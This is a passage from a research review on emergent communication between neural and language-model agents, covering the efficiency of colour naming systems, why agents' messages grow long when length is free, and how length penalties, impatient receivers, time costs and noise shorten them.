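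These results show that designers can control complexity, but not that agents would reduce it on their own. The same is true of any system whose designers penalise information, for instance to save bandwidth between agents. Each colour message in these experiments is a single item from a learned list, so the penalty applies to the information in a message rather than its length.

### Good scores are easy to get

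Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, found that a great many naming systems can achieve near-optimal scores, which makes such a score weaker evidence of pressure for efficiency. They generated 800 artificial systems with between 3 and 10 names each. For each name, they picked a random colour chip as its centre and made the name more likely for colours closer to that centre. They kept only systems whose complexity fell within the human range.

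All 800 were highly efficient, although neither learning nor communication had shaped them, and as a group they scored better than the human languages. About 38 per cent were unlike any language in the survey, and even these were more efficient than the human languages.

As the four-shade example suggests, a system gets much of the available accuracy by giving similar colours the same name, wherever it draws the boundaries. Neural networks may do this without any pressure to be efficient, because they tend to respond similarly to similar inputs. The efficiency of their codes could then be a by-product of how they generalise.

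Zaslavsky and colleagues had anticipated a version of this objection. They made 39 artificial variants of each language by shifting all its colour names around the range of hues by the same amount. The real system scored better than every variant in 93 per cent of languages, so the position of the boundaries matters. But this test compares each language only with shifted copies of itself, so it does not answer the objection based on randomly centred categories.

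Carlsson and colleagues also divided the chips into stripes by hue alone, so that the palest and darkest versions of a hue had the same name. These categories were compact and easy for a network to learn, but they were not especially efficient.

So a good score rules out some codes, but it doesn't show what made a code efficient. Chaabouni and colleagues' channel experiment is better evidence about causes than their comparison with human languages, because efficiency changes when the researchers change the training. Complexity also helps to distinguish explanations, since two codes can lie near the curve and still differ greatly in how many distinctions they make.

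### Learning across generations

Carlsson and colleagues used this difference to separate the effects of learning and communication. In their simulation, a new sender learns from 300 examples of colours that the previous sender has named. A new receiver then learns from that sender, and the two play Kågebäck and colleagues' game, in which both learn from a shared reward. Finally, the sender names colours for the next generation. This repeats until the code settles or 250 generations have passed.

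With both learning and communication, the median efficiency loss was 0.07 bits, and all the codes fell within the human range of complexity, even when the agents had 100 words to use. When the agents started from the 302 efficient random systems that were unlike human languages, the average dissimilarity to the nearest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25. Efficiency improved only slightly, so codes can become more human-like without becoming much more efficient.

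The researchers then removed one part of the process at a time. Without communication, the codes were still quite efficient but tended to be too simple, and about 6 per cent ended up using the same word for all colours. Without repeated learning, the codes tended to be more complex, some well beyond the human range.

In the second result, Kågebäck and colleagues' agents also sent single discrete symbols, but their codes were not always as simple as those in Chaabouni and colleagues' game, so a discrete channel cannot fully explain that simplicity. The codes probably differ because the games reward agents differently. Kågebäck and colleagues' game gives a higher reward the closer the receiver gets to the exact colour, so finer names keep improving the score. In Chaabouni and colleagues' game, the receiver only had to reject one distractor.

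Repeated learning seems to simplify a code because each new sender has to generalise from a limited set of examples. A name that covers few colours may not appear among those examples, and the next sender then has no way to learn it. Simple codes are therefore easier to pass on, even if a more complex code would earn more reward in the game.

The simulation may also explain the missing yellow category. With three words, most codes resembled real three-word languages, and a smaller group resembled the theoretical optimum. Human languages may therefore have ended up with a slightly worse solution because it was easier to reach.

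### Language models

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, tested whether language models simplify colour names in a similar way. They first asked 39 models to name the chips with 14 English colour terms. Many did poorly, and only some of the larger models trained to follow instructions came close to matching English speakers. The researchers chose four large models for the main experiment.

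In that experiment, a model read a prompt that paired colours with nonsense words such as "Tovo" and "Feglu". The prompt gave each colour as three numbers labelled only "features". The first pairings were random, with six examples for each available word. The model then named all 330 chips, and a random sample of its answers became the examples for the next generation. This process ran for up to 13 generations. The models had no partner to communicate with and received no reward, and their weights did not change.

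All four models' naming systems became more efficient and came close to the curve after about four generations. The final systems from Gemini 2.0, an older Google model, were spread across the whole range of complexity found in human naming systems. Those from Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B were at the simple end of that range, much like those of Carlsson and colleagues' networks when they learned without communicating. Shifting the final systems around the range of hues clearly made Gemini's less efficient, but the results for the other three models were less conclusive.

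Imel and Zaslavsky interpret this as a bias towards efficient compression that nobody trained into the models. The nonsense words make it unlikely that the models were just repeating English colour terms. But the three numbers were red, green and blue values, which are common online, and a model could have learned from human text which values belong together. When the researchers gave the best models CIELAB coordinates in the English task, the models' naming became much worse, and the researchers then used only red, green and blue values in the main experiment. They acknowledge that the origin of the bias is unclear.

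They also had Gemini name stimuli from a less familiar domain, circles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Gemini had difficulty when the prompt described the circles in numbers. With images, its four categories became more compact over the generations. The researchers did not measure how efficient these categories were, so their evidence for near-optimal naming comes only from colour.

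## Why messages grow long when length is free

The colour-naming networks sent one symbol for each colour, but agents that write strings of symbols can also use more symbols than they need. Under the channel-cost explanation, these agents have no reason to be brief when length isn't penalised, but the explanation doesn't predict how long their messages will be. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, found that messages grew almost as long as the game allowed and that the most common inputs got the longest messages.

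### A thousand inputs and up to thirty symbols

In their game, the sender sees one of 1,000 numbered inputs, and the receiver has to name it from the message alone. Some inputs come up far more often than others, as words do in a language. The input with frequency rank r has the probability

p(r) = (1/r) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000)

The most common input therefore appears in about 13 per cent of rounds, and the rarest appears a thousand times less often. The sender writes one symbol at a time until it picks an end marker or reaches the length limit. In the version closest to human writing, it chooses from 40 symbols and can write up to 30 per message. Both figures include the end marker.

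Both agents are LSTMs, neural networks that process a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state after each. They learned by the hybrid method from the Guess Number experiments, with the usual bonus for unpredictable choices and no penalty on message length.

The agents could have managed with very short messages. One possible message is the end marker alone, 39 have one symbol before the marker, and 1,521 have two. The optimal code gives the shortest message to the most common input, the 39 next shortest to the next 39 most common inputs, and messages with two symbols before the marker to the remaining 960. Weighted by how often each input comes up, the optimal code's messages average 2.29 symbols, while the trained agents' messages averaged 29.40. On the same measure, the 1,000 most common words average 3.68 letters in English and 3.14 in Arabic.

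The long messages that Chaabouni and colleagues found probably don't result from how they selected runs. They analysed only runs in which the agents got more than 99 per cent of inputs right, an average of 25 out of 48 in the settings they report. This would overstate message length if pairs with short codes fail more often. But when Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, trained the same kind of agents in the same game, all six runs succeeded and messages still averaged 29.6 symbols. Chaabouni and colleagues also got very long messages when every input was equally likely, so messages don't grow long only because some inputs are more common than others.

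### Random typing

A high average message length does not by itself prove that training favours long messages. A sender that picks among 40 symbols at random has only a 1 in 40 chance of stopping at each step, so its messages will usually be long. To allow for this, Chaabouni and colleagues compared the agents with an imaginary monkey typing at random, a baseline linguists have used since the 1950s.

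The typewriter has a keys, one of which is the end marker, and the monkey hits them all equally often. The researchers draw the inputs one by one without replacement, so that common inputs tend to come first, and let the monkey type a message for each. If another input already has that message, they discard it and the monkey tries again. Leaving these discards aside, the probability that a message has length l is

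P(l) = (1/a)(1 − 1/a)^(l−1)

for any length below the limit, and all the remaining messages stop at the limit. With 40 keys and a limit of 30, about 48 per cent of messages run the full length, and the average is about 21.

The researchers repeated the comparison with other alphabets, keeping the limit at 30. The average lengths, again weighted by frequency, were:

| Symbols available | Trained agents | Random typing | Optimal code |
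|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.98 | 7.56 | 3.55 |
| 10 | 26.73 | 11.27 | 2.82 |
| 40 | 29.40 | 21.30 | 2.29 |
| 1,000 | 29.98 | 29.67 | 1.86 |

With 1,000 symbols, the agents' long messages are little evidence that training lengthened them, because random typing nearly always reaches the length limit too. But with five symbols, the agents' messages were more than three times as long as randomly typed ones, so training must have made them longer.

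Random typing also shows that a code can follow the law of abbreviation without any pressure to save effort. A typewriter with five keys allows only one message of length 1, four of length 2 and 16 of length 3. These short messages soon run out, and most go to common inputs because those tend to come first. Benoit Mandelbrot and George Miller raised this kind of objection to Zipf's explanation in the 1950s. The problem with colour names is similar, since randomly generated systems also scored well. With 40 keys, short messages rarely run out, and common inputs no longer get noticeably shorter messages from random typing.

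### Testing whether common inputs get longer messages

The average length of 29.40 shows that messages are long, but not which inputs get the longest ones, so Chaabouni and colleagues ran a permutation test. They shuffled the 1,000 messages among the inputs and recalculated the weighted average length. They did this 100,000 times and checked where the real average fell among the shuffled ones.

Suppose three inputs have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their messages have 3, 2 and 1 symbols. The average message length, weighted by probability, is 2.5 symbols. The other five ways to assign these lengths to the inputs give averages between 1.5 and 2.3, so this code has the longest average possible with its own messages. A code that follows the law of abbreviation would have an average at or near the shortest possible.

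With alphabets of 5, 10 or 40 symbols, the agents' average message length was greater than that of almost every shuffled code, and the probability of such a result by chance was below 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 symbols, nearly every message reached the length limit, and the test found no significant relation between frequency and length. Shuffling reassigns the messages without changing them, so the test measures only how well a code matches message length to frequency. A code in which every message had exactly 30 symbols would be extremely wasteful, but shuffling would not change its average length.

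The reversal of Zipf's law is statistically reliable but small. In Rita and colleagues' runs, messages averaged 29.6 symbols with all inputs weighted equally and 29.91 with common inputs weighted more heavily. Nearly all the waste therefore comes from messages being long overall. The small difference may arise because agents practise most on common inputs, so anything in training that lengthens messages affects the messages for those inputs more often.

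### The search for a cause in untrained networks

In Zipf's account, the speaker's wish to save effort competes with the listener's need for words that are easy to tell apart. This game doesn't penalise senders for long messages, so Chaabouni and colleagues suspected that the receiver was responsible for the length. They examined networks with random initial weights to find out what each network favours before training.

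The researchers first collected messages from 90 untrained senders. These networks gave every symbol the same probability, and their messages had the same average length as random typing. If the researchers discarded duplicates, untrained senders with a small alphabet would follow the law of abbreviation. So the senders do not start with a preference for long messages.

The researchers then gave 50 untrained receivers four sets of messages: messages from trained senders, randomly typed messages, the optimal code, and words from human languages. For each set, they measured the average distance between the internal states that different messages produced in the receiver. The farther apart two states are, the more easily the receiver can learn to respond to them differently. The trained senders' messages produced the largest distances. Random typing came close only with an alphabet of 1,000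 symbols, when its messages were almost as long as the trained senders'. Human words were harder for these receivers to tell apart.

Chaabouni and colleagues concluded that receivers have a built-in bias toward long messages and that senders adapt to it. This seems likely, but the comparison does not isolate length, because the trained senders' messages also relied heavily on a few symbols and often repeated one several times in a row. In one run with a limit of 11, the message for the most common input was 18, 5, 36, 36, 5, 5, 10, 5, 32, 8 and the end marker. These patterns might also help a receiver tell messages apart. A better test would give untrained receivers longer and shorter versions of the same code.

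Galke and Raviv explain the advantage of longer messages by the number of ways they can differ. An alphabet of k symbols allows k messages of one symbol but kⁿ messages of n symbols. This would matter most early in training, when the sender chooses symbols almost at random. If the sender gave each of 1,000 inputs a random message of two symbols and an end marker, nearly half of the inputs would share their message with another input, but with random messages of 30 symbols, practically none would.

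Two observations support the idea that longer messages help agents find a code. Chaabouni and colleagues' agents learned the game reliably only when there were many more possible messages than inputs. In the four pairs whose training Rita and colleagues plotted, accuracy stayed low while messages grew longer, and the agents began to communicate successfully only after the average length had passed 25 symbols. The timing alone doesn't prove that longer messages helped, since message length and accuracy could both simply take many rounds to increase.

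Chaabouni and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Jasmeen Kanwal and three co-authors in which people, like networks, preferred longer messages when these took no extra effort.

### How much of a message the receiver uses

If longer messages are easier to tell apart, one might expect the trained receiver to use most of their symbols. Rita and colleagues tested this on every message that the receiver understood. They replaced each symbol in turn, except the end marker, with another drawn at random from the alphabet, and gave the altered message to the receiver. If the receiver no longer named the right input, they counted the original symbol as informative.

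On average, only 3.33 symbols per message, or about 11 per cent, were informative. One sentence in the paper gives 19 per cent, but 11 per cent fits its other averages. The informative symbols were always at the end, typically after about 25 symbols that could each change without affecting the answer.

LSTM receivers may favour messages with the informative symbols at the end because they answer from their internal state after the last symbol. Early symbols affect that state only through all the later updates, which can weaken their influence. When Rita and colleagues designed a receiver that has to guess as it reads, the informative symbols came first.

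The researchers then removed the uninformative symbols. The remaining strings followed the law of abbreviation, with fewer symbols for common inputs than for rare ones. They were shorter than human words and close in length to those of the optimal code, which averages 1.96 symbols before the end marker when every input counts equally.

This measure may undercount the useful symbols. If two symbols carry the same information, the receiver can still answer correctly when either one changes, so the test counts neither as informative. The pattern by frequency may also arise because the receiver has had so much practice with common inputs that it recognises them even from damaged messages, which would make fewer of their symbols count as informative. The researchers also measured the lengths of the stripped messages without reporting whether the receiver could still answer correctly from them.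 An LSTM trained on messages of almost 30 symbols might need the filler to reach the right state, even if it hardly matters which symbols the filler contains.

Still, the test shows that a message can be about nine times as long as the part that determines the answer. Measuring message entropy would not reveal the extra length, because a fully successful sender in this game transmits the inputs' entropy of about 7.5 bits whether it uses three symbols or 30. A 30-symbol message in this alphabet could carry about 153 bits.

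In this game the receiver needs to know everything the sender sees, so the sender has no surplus information to leave out. In Guess Number the sender could leave information out, and entropy stayed fairly close to the minimum even when the agents wrote strings. Together, the two games show that a code can carry little surplus information and still be longer than necessary, so whatever discourages surplus information in training evidently does not discourage surplus symbols. Most of the filler in the finished code looks like a by-product, though longer messages may have helped the agents while they were learning.

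### A preference hidden in the training objective

Ueda and Taniguchi (2023), in *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments*, trace long messages to the formula that agents are trained to maximise. In the usual version of the game, this is the average of

log R(x|m)

where R(x|m) is the probability that the receiver assigns to the correct input x after reading message m. Ueda and Taniguchi compare the game to a variational autoencoder, a type of model that compresses data into a code and then reconstructs the data from it. Such a model also includes a prior, an assumption about how likely each code is before the model sees any data.

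The usual objective contains no prior over messages, but adding one that treats all messages as equally likely would not change training. With N possible messages, it would add the same constant, log(1/N), to the score of every message. Ueda and Taniguchi therefore regard this prior as implicit in the usual objective.

A uniform prior over messages strongly favours long ones because there are so many more of them. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, each extra position multiplies the number of possible messages by 39, so about 97 per cent of all messages have the maximum length of 30. Ueda and Taniguchi argue that this unnatural prior makes agents' messages unnaturally long. They present this as an additional interpretation, compatible with the one based on the receiver's preference.

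The mathematics is correct, but the causal claim is less convincing. A constant gives the sender no reason to choose one message over another, so the hidden prior would favour long messages only if the objective also rewarded the sender for spreading its choices over all possible messages. The usual bonus for unpredictability resembles this reward, but Ueda and Taniguchi acknowledge that the two are not mathematically equal. The bonus applies to each symbol separately and, as they write it, is averaged over the length of the message. By itself, it would lead to random typing. With five symbols, random typing gives an average length of about 5 if duplicates are allowed, whereas the trained agents reached almost 27.

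A further difficulty comes from their own treatment of length penalties. They show that subtracting α for each symbol is equivalent to a prior under which a message has length k with a probability proportional to

e^((γ − α)k), where γ = ln(a − 1)

This prior favours short messages only if α is greater than γ, which is about 3.66 for 40 symbols. Yet when Chaabouni and colleagues added a penalty with an α of 0.5, the average length fell to 7.22, even though the prior still heavily favoured long messages. So the prior alone cannot determine how long messages become.

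Ueda and Taniguchi also trained agents with a different prior. The receiver learns to predict each symbol from the ones before it, and the agents lose reward when the sender uses symbols that the receiver gave a low probability. They repeated the game with 1,000 inputs, messages of up to 30 symbols and alphabets of 5 to 40 symbols. Averaged over 32 runs, common inputs tended to get shorter messages, although messages were longer with larger alphabets. This shows that changing the objective can bring back the law of abbreviation, but not that a hidden prior caused the original result, because the new objective penalizes every unpredictable symbol and so can reduce the reward for longer messages.

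### Later work and other kinds of network

Few researchers have followed up the 2019 result directly. Ueda and Taniguchi observe that most later work on signalling games has used single symbols or messages of fixed length, which leaves no variation in length to measure.

*The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents* (Mihai, Weber and Franzon, 2026) is a recent exception. Its sender saw a picture of one to five dots and described it in up to five symbols from a vocabulary of three. The receiver had to pick out a picture with the same number of dots. In one version, the training pictures ranged from 100 with one dot to 700 with five dots, and another version reversed this order. The more common numbers did not get shorter messages in either version.

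This result agrees with the earlier finding that frequency alone does not produce the law of abbreviation, but the test is weak because an experiment with only five meanings and three runs per version could easily miss a small effect in either direction. Mihai and colleagues attribute the result partly to the lack of a penalty for long messages, yet their supplementary material lists a small length penalty of 0.005 for these runs, which may have been too weak to matter.

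All these agents wrote and read their messages with recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time. Modern language models use transformers, which can draw directly on any earlier position in a text. Chaabouni and colleagues left transformers to later research, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of their length experiment using transformers. *Emergent Communication with Attention* (2023) uses transformer agents in a signalling game, but it studies whether parts of a message correspond to attributes of an object. Kharitonov and colleagues mention that transformers gave similar results to recurrent networks in preliminary runs of Guess Number, but those results concern entropy rather than message length.

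The receiver's bias toward long messages might not carry over to transformers. A transformer does not have to pass early symbols through a long series of updates, so it is less likely to depend on the last few. A simple first check would be to measure how well untrained transformers separate long and short messages.

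## What happens when length or time has a price

If messages grow long because nothing penalizes length, a penalty on length should shorten them. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this in the same 2019 paper that reported the long messages, and the penalty did shorten them. But it also stopped many pairs of agents from learning to communicate, so later researchers looked for other ways to penalize length or time.

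### A fixed price per symbol

The researchers kept the game with 1,000 inputs, 40 symbols and a limit of 30 symbols per message. They added one term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = −ln R(x|m) + α|m|

The first term is the receiver's error, which is zero when the receiver assigns probability 1 to the correct input x. In the second term, |m| is the number of symbols in the message, including the end marker, and α is the penalty per symbol. Only the sender learns from this penalty, because the receiver does not choose the message's length.

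With α at 0.5, the average length, weighted by how often each input comes up, fell from 29.40 to 7.22 symbols. The law of abbreviation also appeared, with messages getting steadily longer from the most common input to the 40th and then staying at roughly the same length. But the average was still more than three times the optimal code's 2.29 symbols. As α rose, agents learned more slowly and fewer runs succeeded. In a version with 1,000 symbols, an α of 1 produced a nearly optimal code, but agents could not be trained to communicate at higher values of α.

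A price on length affects common inputs most because the sender pays it in every round. On average, an extra symbol in the message for the most common input costs 1,000 times as much as one in the message for the rarest. Suppose two inputs have probabilities p₁ and p₂ and messages of lengths l₁ and l₂. Swapping the messages reduces the average length by

(p₁ − p₂)(l₁ − l₂)

If the more common of two inputs has the longer message, swapping their messages reduces the average length. A code with the lowest possible average length therefore cannot contain such a pair. *Compression and the origins of Zipf's law of abbreviation* (2015) develops a general version of this argument, in which minimising the average cost of a code can produce the law.

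People respond to similar incentives. In *Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and the Principle of Least Effort*, Kanwal, Smith and colleagues (2017) paid participants to communicate accurately and quickly in a miniature language. The participants came to follow the law, using shorter words for more frequent meanings.

### When silence is cheaper

Some arithmetic helps explain the failed runs. At an α of 0.5, a perfect code with 30-symbol messages has no error but a length penalty of 15. A receiver that learns nothing from the message can give all 1,000 inputs the same probability, which makes its error ln 1000, or about 6.9. If it has learned how common each input is, its average error falls to about 5.2.

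| Code, with α at 0.5 | Error | Price of symbols | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, 30 symbols | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| End marker only | 5.2 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| Perfect, average of 7.22 symbols | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Perfect, average of 2.29 symbols | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Agents that stay silent are therefore penalized less than agents that use a perfect code averaging more than about 11 symbols per message. A short code would still be better than silence, but the agents have to find it without first using the long messages that usually help them learn.

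The sender and receiver also have to find a code quickly. An untrained sender in this game produces about 21 random symbols, and the receiver cannot interpret any of them. Each symbol the sender drops immediately reduces the penalty by 0.5, whereas a distinctive message reduces the error only after the receiver has learned what it means. The sender may therefore cut its messages down to just the end marker before the pair has a code. The pair may then get stuck, because the sender would be penalized for adding symbols that the receiver ignores.

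This reasoning is based on the loss, not on observations of the failed runs, but it is consistent with them. It also suggests that some runs fail even though communicating would give a lower loss than silence. With 1,000 symbols, silence has a lower loss than the optimal code only when α exceeds about 6, so if training fails with α between 1 and 6, the agents have failed to find a code that would have lowered their loss.

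### A late price and an impatient receiver

Rita and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by letting agents explore long messages first. Their 2020 system, LazImpa, combines a "lazy" sender with an "impatient" receiver. The lazy sender pays for each symbol at a price that depends on the pair's accuracy:

α = accuracy⁴⁵ / 10

The penalty per symbol, α, is still below 0.001 when the pair gets 90 per cent of rounds right. It reaches about 0.01 at 95 per cent, 0.06 at 99 per cent and 0.1 at 100 per cent. Even at that maximum, the penalty for a 30-symbol message is only 3, which is less than the error of an uninformed receiver, so a pair with a perfect code never does better by staying silent.

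The impatient receiver guesses the input after every symbol, and its training loss is the average error over all these guesses. In tests, only its guess at the end marker counts. Suppose its error is 5.2 until it identifies the input and zero afterwards. If it identifies the input only at the 28th symbol of a 30-symbol message, the average error is about 4.7. If it does so at the third symbol, the average is about 0.35. The sender can therefore greatly reduce the loss by putting the useful symbols first.

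All six runs succeeded, and messages became about as short as human words. The human figures below are averages over the 1,000 most common words in each of English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish.

| Code | Average length, weighted by frequency | Average length, all inputs equal | Informative symbols per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agents | 29.91 | 29.6 | 3.33 |
| LazImpa | 3.78 | 5.49 | 2.67 |
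| Human languages | 3.55 | 5.46 | not measured |
| Optimal code | 2.29 | 2.96 | 1.96 |

About 60 per cent of symbols were informative, compared with 11 per cent for ordinary agents. The rest came at the end of the message, after the receiver could already identify the input. The agents also used some symbols much more than others, which explains most of the remaining gap between their informative symbols and the optimal code.

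Rita and colleagues then removed one change at a time. With an impatient receiver and no penalty on length, messages grew to about 20 symbols and never became shorter. Common inputs still got shorter messages than rare ones, so impatience alone was enough to produce the law of abbreviation.

The way the impatient receiver averages its errors may explain both results. Symbols that come after the receiver has identified the input add correct guesses, which lower the average error. If the receiver needs three symbols to identify an input, its first two guesses are wrong, which is half the guesses in a four-symbol message but only two of the 30 in a full-length one. The sender can therefore gain by adding filler at the end. Filler brings no such gain when the receiver recognises the input from the first symbol, which is most likely for common inputs.

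When a lazy sender was paired with an ordinary receiver, messages stayed close to the maximum length. The receiver relies on the last few symbols of a long message, so shortening the message reduced accuracy, which in turn removed the length penalty.

### Why the fixed price worked with an ordinary receiver

This last result seems to contradict the 2019 experiment, in which an ordinary receiver learned to understand much shorter messages. The difference probably comes from how the two penalties respond to mistakes. The fixed penalty of 0.5 applies from the first round and stays the same however badly the agents do. Pairs that keep using long messages are still penalised heavily, so they must find a short code or fail. Chaabouni and colleagues measured length only in the successful runs. The scheduled penalty is at most a fifth as large, and it drops by about nine-tenths if accuracy falls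 from 100 to 95 per cent, so a pair can return to its long code with almost no penalty.

Ordinary receivers can therefore use short codes, but they have trouble switching from a long code to a short one. Rita and colleagues overstate their result in saying that nearly optimal codes emerge only if both agents are modified. With an α of 1 and 1,000 symbols, the 2019 agents reached a nearly optimal code with an ordinary receiver. The two studies also used networks and training batches of different sizes, so the explanation based on the schedule still needs a direct test.

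The impatient receiver seems to help LazImpa's agents partly because it lets them shorten messages gradually, improving their score at each step. Once the receiver can identify an input from the first three symbols, the sender can drop the last symbol of a long message without causing an error, then drop another. An ordinary receiver may fail as soon as one symbol is dropped.

Ueda and Taniguchi faced a similar timing problem when they penalized agents for unpredictable symbols. They interpret this penalty as the mental effort a listener needs to process an unexpected word. They started the penalty near zero and raised it during training, because a high penalty at the start can lead to messages that no longer depend on the input.

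This penalty affected the structure of messages as well as their length. The researchers used 4,096 objects with two to 12 attributes and divided messages wherever the next symbol became harder to predict, which is where word boundaries tend to fall in human languages. Messages about objects with more attributes contained more segments, as one would expect if segments behaved somewhat like words. Neither the usual objective nor a fixed penalty on length had this effect. The segments were not fully like words, though, because similarity between objects still matched similarity between messages more closely when messages were compared by single symbols than by whole segments.

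### When talking takes time from acting

In a signalling game, the designer has to add any penalty on symbols. Outside such games, communication itself often slows an agent down, as when it stops to ask for directions. *Over-communicate no more* (Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues, 2022) compared this kind of delay with a penalty on messages.

In their task, the receiver moves through a maze towards a target that only the sender can see. The receiver sees either nothing or the three cells in front of it. The sender has four signals and a null signal, which never carries a penalty. Both agents get a reward of 1 if the receiver reaches the target within 100 steps, and this reward loses 1 per cent of its value with each step. The main maze has two junctions on each route, and the shortest route takes nine steps.

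The researchers trained agents under four conditions:

- **Free signals.** The sender can send a signal at every step at no cost.
- **A fixed penalty.** The sender loses 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 for each signal other than the null one.
- **A rising penalty.** The penalty starts at zero and increases in stages, usually after the pair has reached a high success rate.
- **A cost in time.** The receiver gets a signal only if it stands still for a step to ask for one.

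When signals were free, agents solved the maze, but the sender signalled at every step. Under the fixed penalty, senders sent few signals early in training, and few pairs learned to reach the target reliably. Under the rising penalty, agents learned about as well as with free signals but used only slightly fewer. Making signals take time worked best. Receivers without memory asked about 2.06 times per maze when they could see ahead and 9.76 times when they could not, close to the optimal 2 and 9. They also reached the target as reliably as agents with free signals, though they took slightly longer routes in some of the other mazes.

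The failures under a fixed penalty resemble those in the signalling game. An untrained receiver may wander for all 100 steps. If each signal carries a penalty of 0.05, a sender that signals at every step could lose up to 5, before discounting, and still miss the reward of 1. Staying silent is therefore safer until the pair has learned to use the signals.

Asking for a signal affects the reward very differently, because each request delays success by one step. This lowers the reward by about 0.01 when the pair succeeds, roughly the same as the smallest penalty, but a request doesn't change the reward in an attempt that would fail anyway. The delay therefore starts to matter mainly when agents begin to succeed, much like the length penalty in LazImpa, although nobody had to design a schedule for it.

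The experiment also changed who decides when to communicate, so it does not show that time itself made the difference. Under the penalties, the sender has to judge whether the receiver needs help. When requests take time, the receiver decides, and it can use what it sees, for example by continuing without advice when there is a corridor ahead. Penalizing requests without making them take time would help separate these effects.

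The rising penalty had only a weak effect, similar to what Rita and colleagues found with an ordinary receiver. Kalinowska and colleagues observed that agents seldom changed a working code even as the penalty increased. A sender that omits a familiar signal may confuse the receiver and lose the whole reward, which would explain why the pair keeps using signals it could learn to do without.

Even the agents that lost time by signalling did not always use as few signals as possible. A receiver with memory could have learned the whole route from one signal, since there were only four possible targets, but these receivers kept asking at the junctions. In a separate test, pairs learned less reliably when the sender had to give all its directions at the start, so information seems easier to learn when the receiver can act on it immediately.

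### Noise and the value of redundancy

Ueda and Washio (2021), in *On the Relationship between Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and Interfering Noise*, asked whether limited memory might lead agents to shorten their messages even without an explicit penalty for length. They simulated this limit by adding random noise to the networks' internal states during training. In separate runs, they placed the noise in the sender, the receiver or the channel. The game had 256 inputs and 40 symbols.

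Before testing noise, they addressed the bonus for unpredictable choices, which they suspected of lengthening messages. Once a sender has learned to end a message at a certain point, the bonus rewards it for making that choice less predictable, so it becomes less likely to stop there. Halving the bonus at each successive symbol shortened messages, but it also reduced the number of successful runs from 16 out of 16 to 7. Part of the length of messages when length isn't penalized may therefore be a by-product of a bonus that researchers add to help agents learn.

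This change did not produce Zipf's law of abbreviation. Common inputs still tended to get longer messages, with a correlation of 0.33, where positive values mean the reverse of the law. For the noise experiments, the researchers kept the reduced bonus and added a penalty on messages longer than 30 symbols.

Noise in the sender lowered the correlation to 0.11 at low and medium levels and to 0.01 at the highest level. Ueda and Washio suggest that noise builds up as the sender writes, which makes long messages hard to produce consistently. They describe sender noise as one factor behind the law of abbreviation, but in their results it only removed the preference for longer messages on common inputs and did not create a preference for shorter ones. Only 6 of 32 runs succeeded at the highest noise level, so the result also rests on few agents.

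Noise in the receiver made little difference, perhaps because the receiver already relied mostly on the later symbols, so forgetting the earlier ones did little harm.

Channel noise replaced each symbol with a random one 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the time, but never changed the end marker. Common inputs still got longer messages. As the noise increased, the receiver depended less on any single symbol, which means the messages had become more redundant.

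Redundancy is useful in a noisy channel, though it wastes symbols in one without noise. If each symbol has a 10 per cent chance of changing, a sender that writes a symbol once will be misunderstood 10 per cent of the time. If it writes the symbol three times and the receiver goes by the majority, it will be misunderstood less than 3 per cent of the time. The longer code may then be more efficient, depending on how much worse an error is than sending two extra symbols.

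Human words seem to reflect a similar balance. *Word Forms Reflect Trade-Offs Between Speaker Effort and Robust Listener Recognition* argues that speakers' tendency to save effort competes with listeners' need to recognise rare words, which must therefore be more distinctive. A penalty on length alone leaves out the listeners' need.

### Short codes that never had a price

Galke and Raviv conclude from the work on lazy and impatient agents that adding suitable biases can remove many differences between agents' codes and human languages. The experiments support this for message length. Penalizing each symbol is enough to make codes short if agents can still learn under the penalty. But researchers cannot infer from a short code that its symbols were penalized, because other processes can also produce short codes.

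Random typing with a small alphabet produces the law of abbreviation without any pressure for efficiency, and *A cultural evolutionary model for the law of abbreviation* proposes a model in which cultural evolution does the same. The paper also criticises the standard explanation, that speakers minimise effort. It argues that this leaves unclear why long words exist at all and does not account for the many rare words that are short, which weaken the link between frequency and length in real languages.

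The first objection is easier to answer with the agent experiments than the second. There are only so many short messages, so even an optimal code needs longer ones for most inputs. But an optimal code never gives a rare input a shorter message than a common one, so if a language has many short, rare words, something other than a penalty on length must explain part of its pattern.

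## Language-model agents under length limits and token costs

Language models start with English, whereas small networks have to develop a code before they can shorten it. Two language models can describe pictures to each other without joint training, so a length penalty is less likely to prevent them from communicating at all. They also follow instructions, so an experimenter can get shorter messages by asking for them.

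Longer messages also cost more money, because language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies usually charge for each one. In *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) put weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, at 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 and 27 trillion in March 2026. When several agents work together, their messages often accumulate in a shared history. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) points out that later agents process the same wordy message again and again.

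The operator of a language-model agent pays for its tokens, and paying more doesn't change the model's weights. Token prices therefore affect the agent's language only if someone builds them into its training or instructions.

### Invented names that grow longer

*Searching for Structure* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, 2024) studied language models that faced no penalty or limit on length. Pairs of agents based on Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, had to name groups of one, two or three shapes. With three kinds of shape and three colours, there were 27 possible items. Each agent's prompt listed names for 15 of them, initially random ones such as "watopo". The agents took turns naming an item for the other to identify. The models' weights never changed, but new names replaced old ones in the prompt, which also recorded whether the last attempt at each item had succeeded.

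In 15 simulations, the agents identified about 70 per cent of items in the first round and 75 per cent later, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Similar items developed similar names, but the names also grew longer from round toround, whereas people in comparable experiments usually shorten theirs. The researchers then passed languages through eight generations of agents. The names grew even longer and became more ambiguous, as the share of unique names fell from 71 to 52 per cent.

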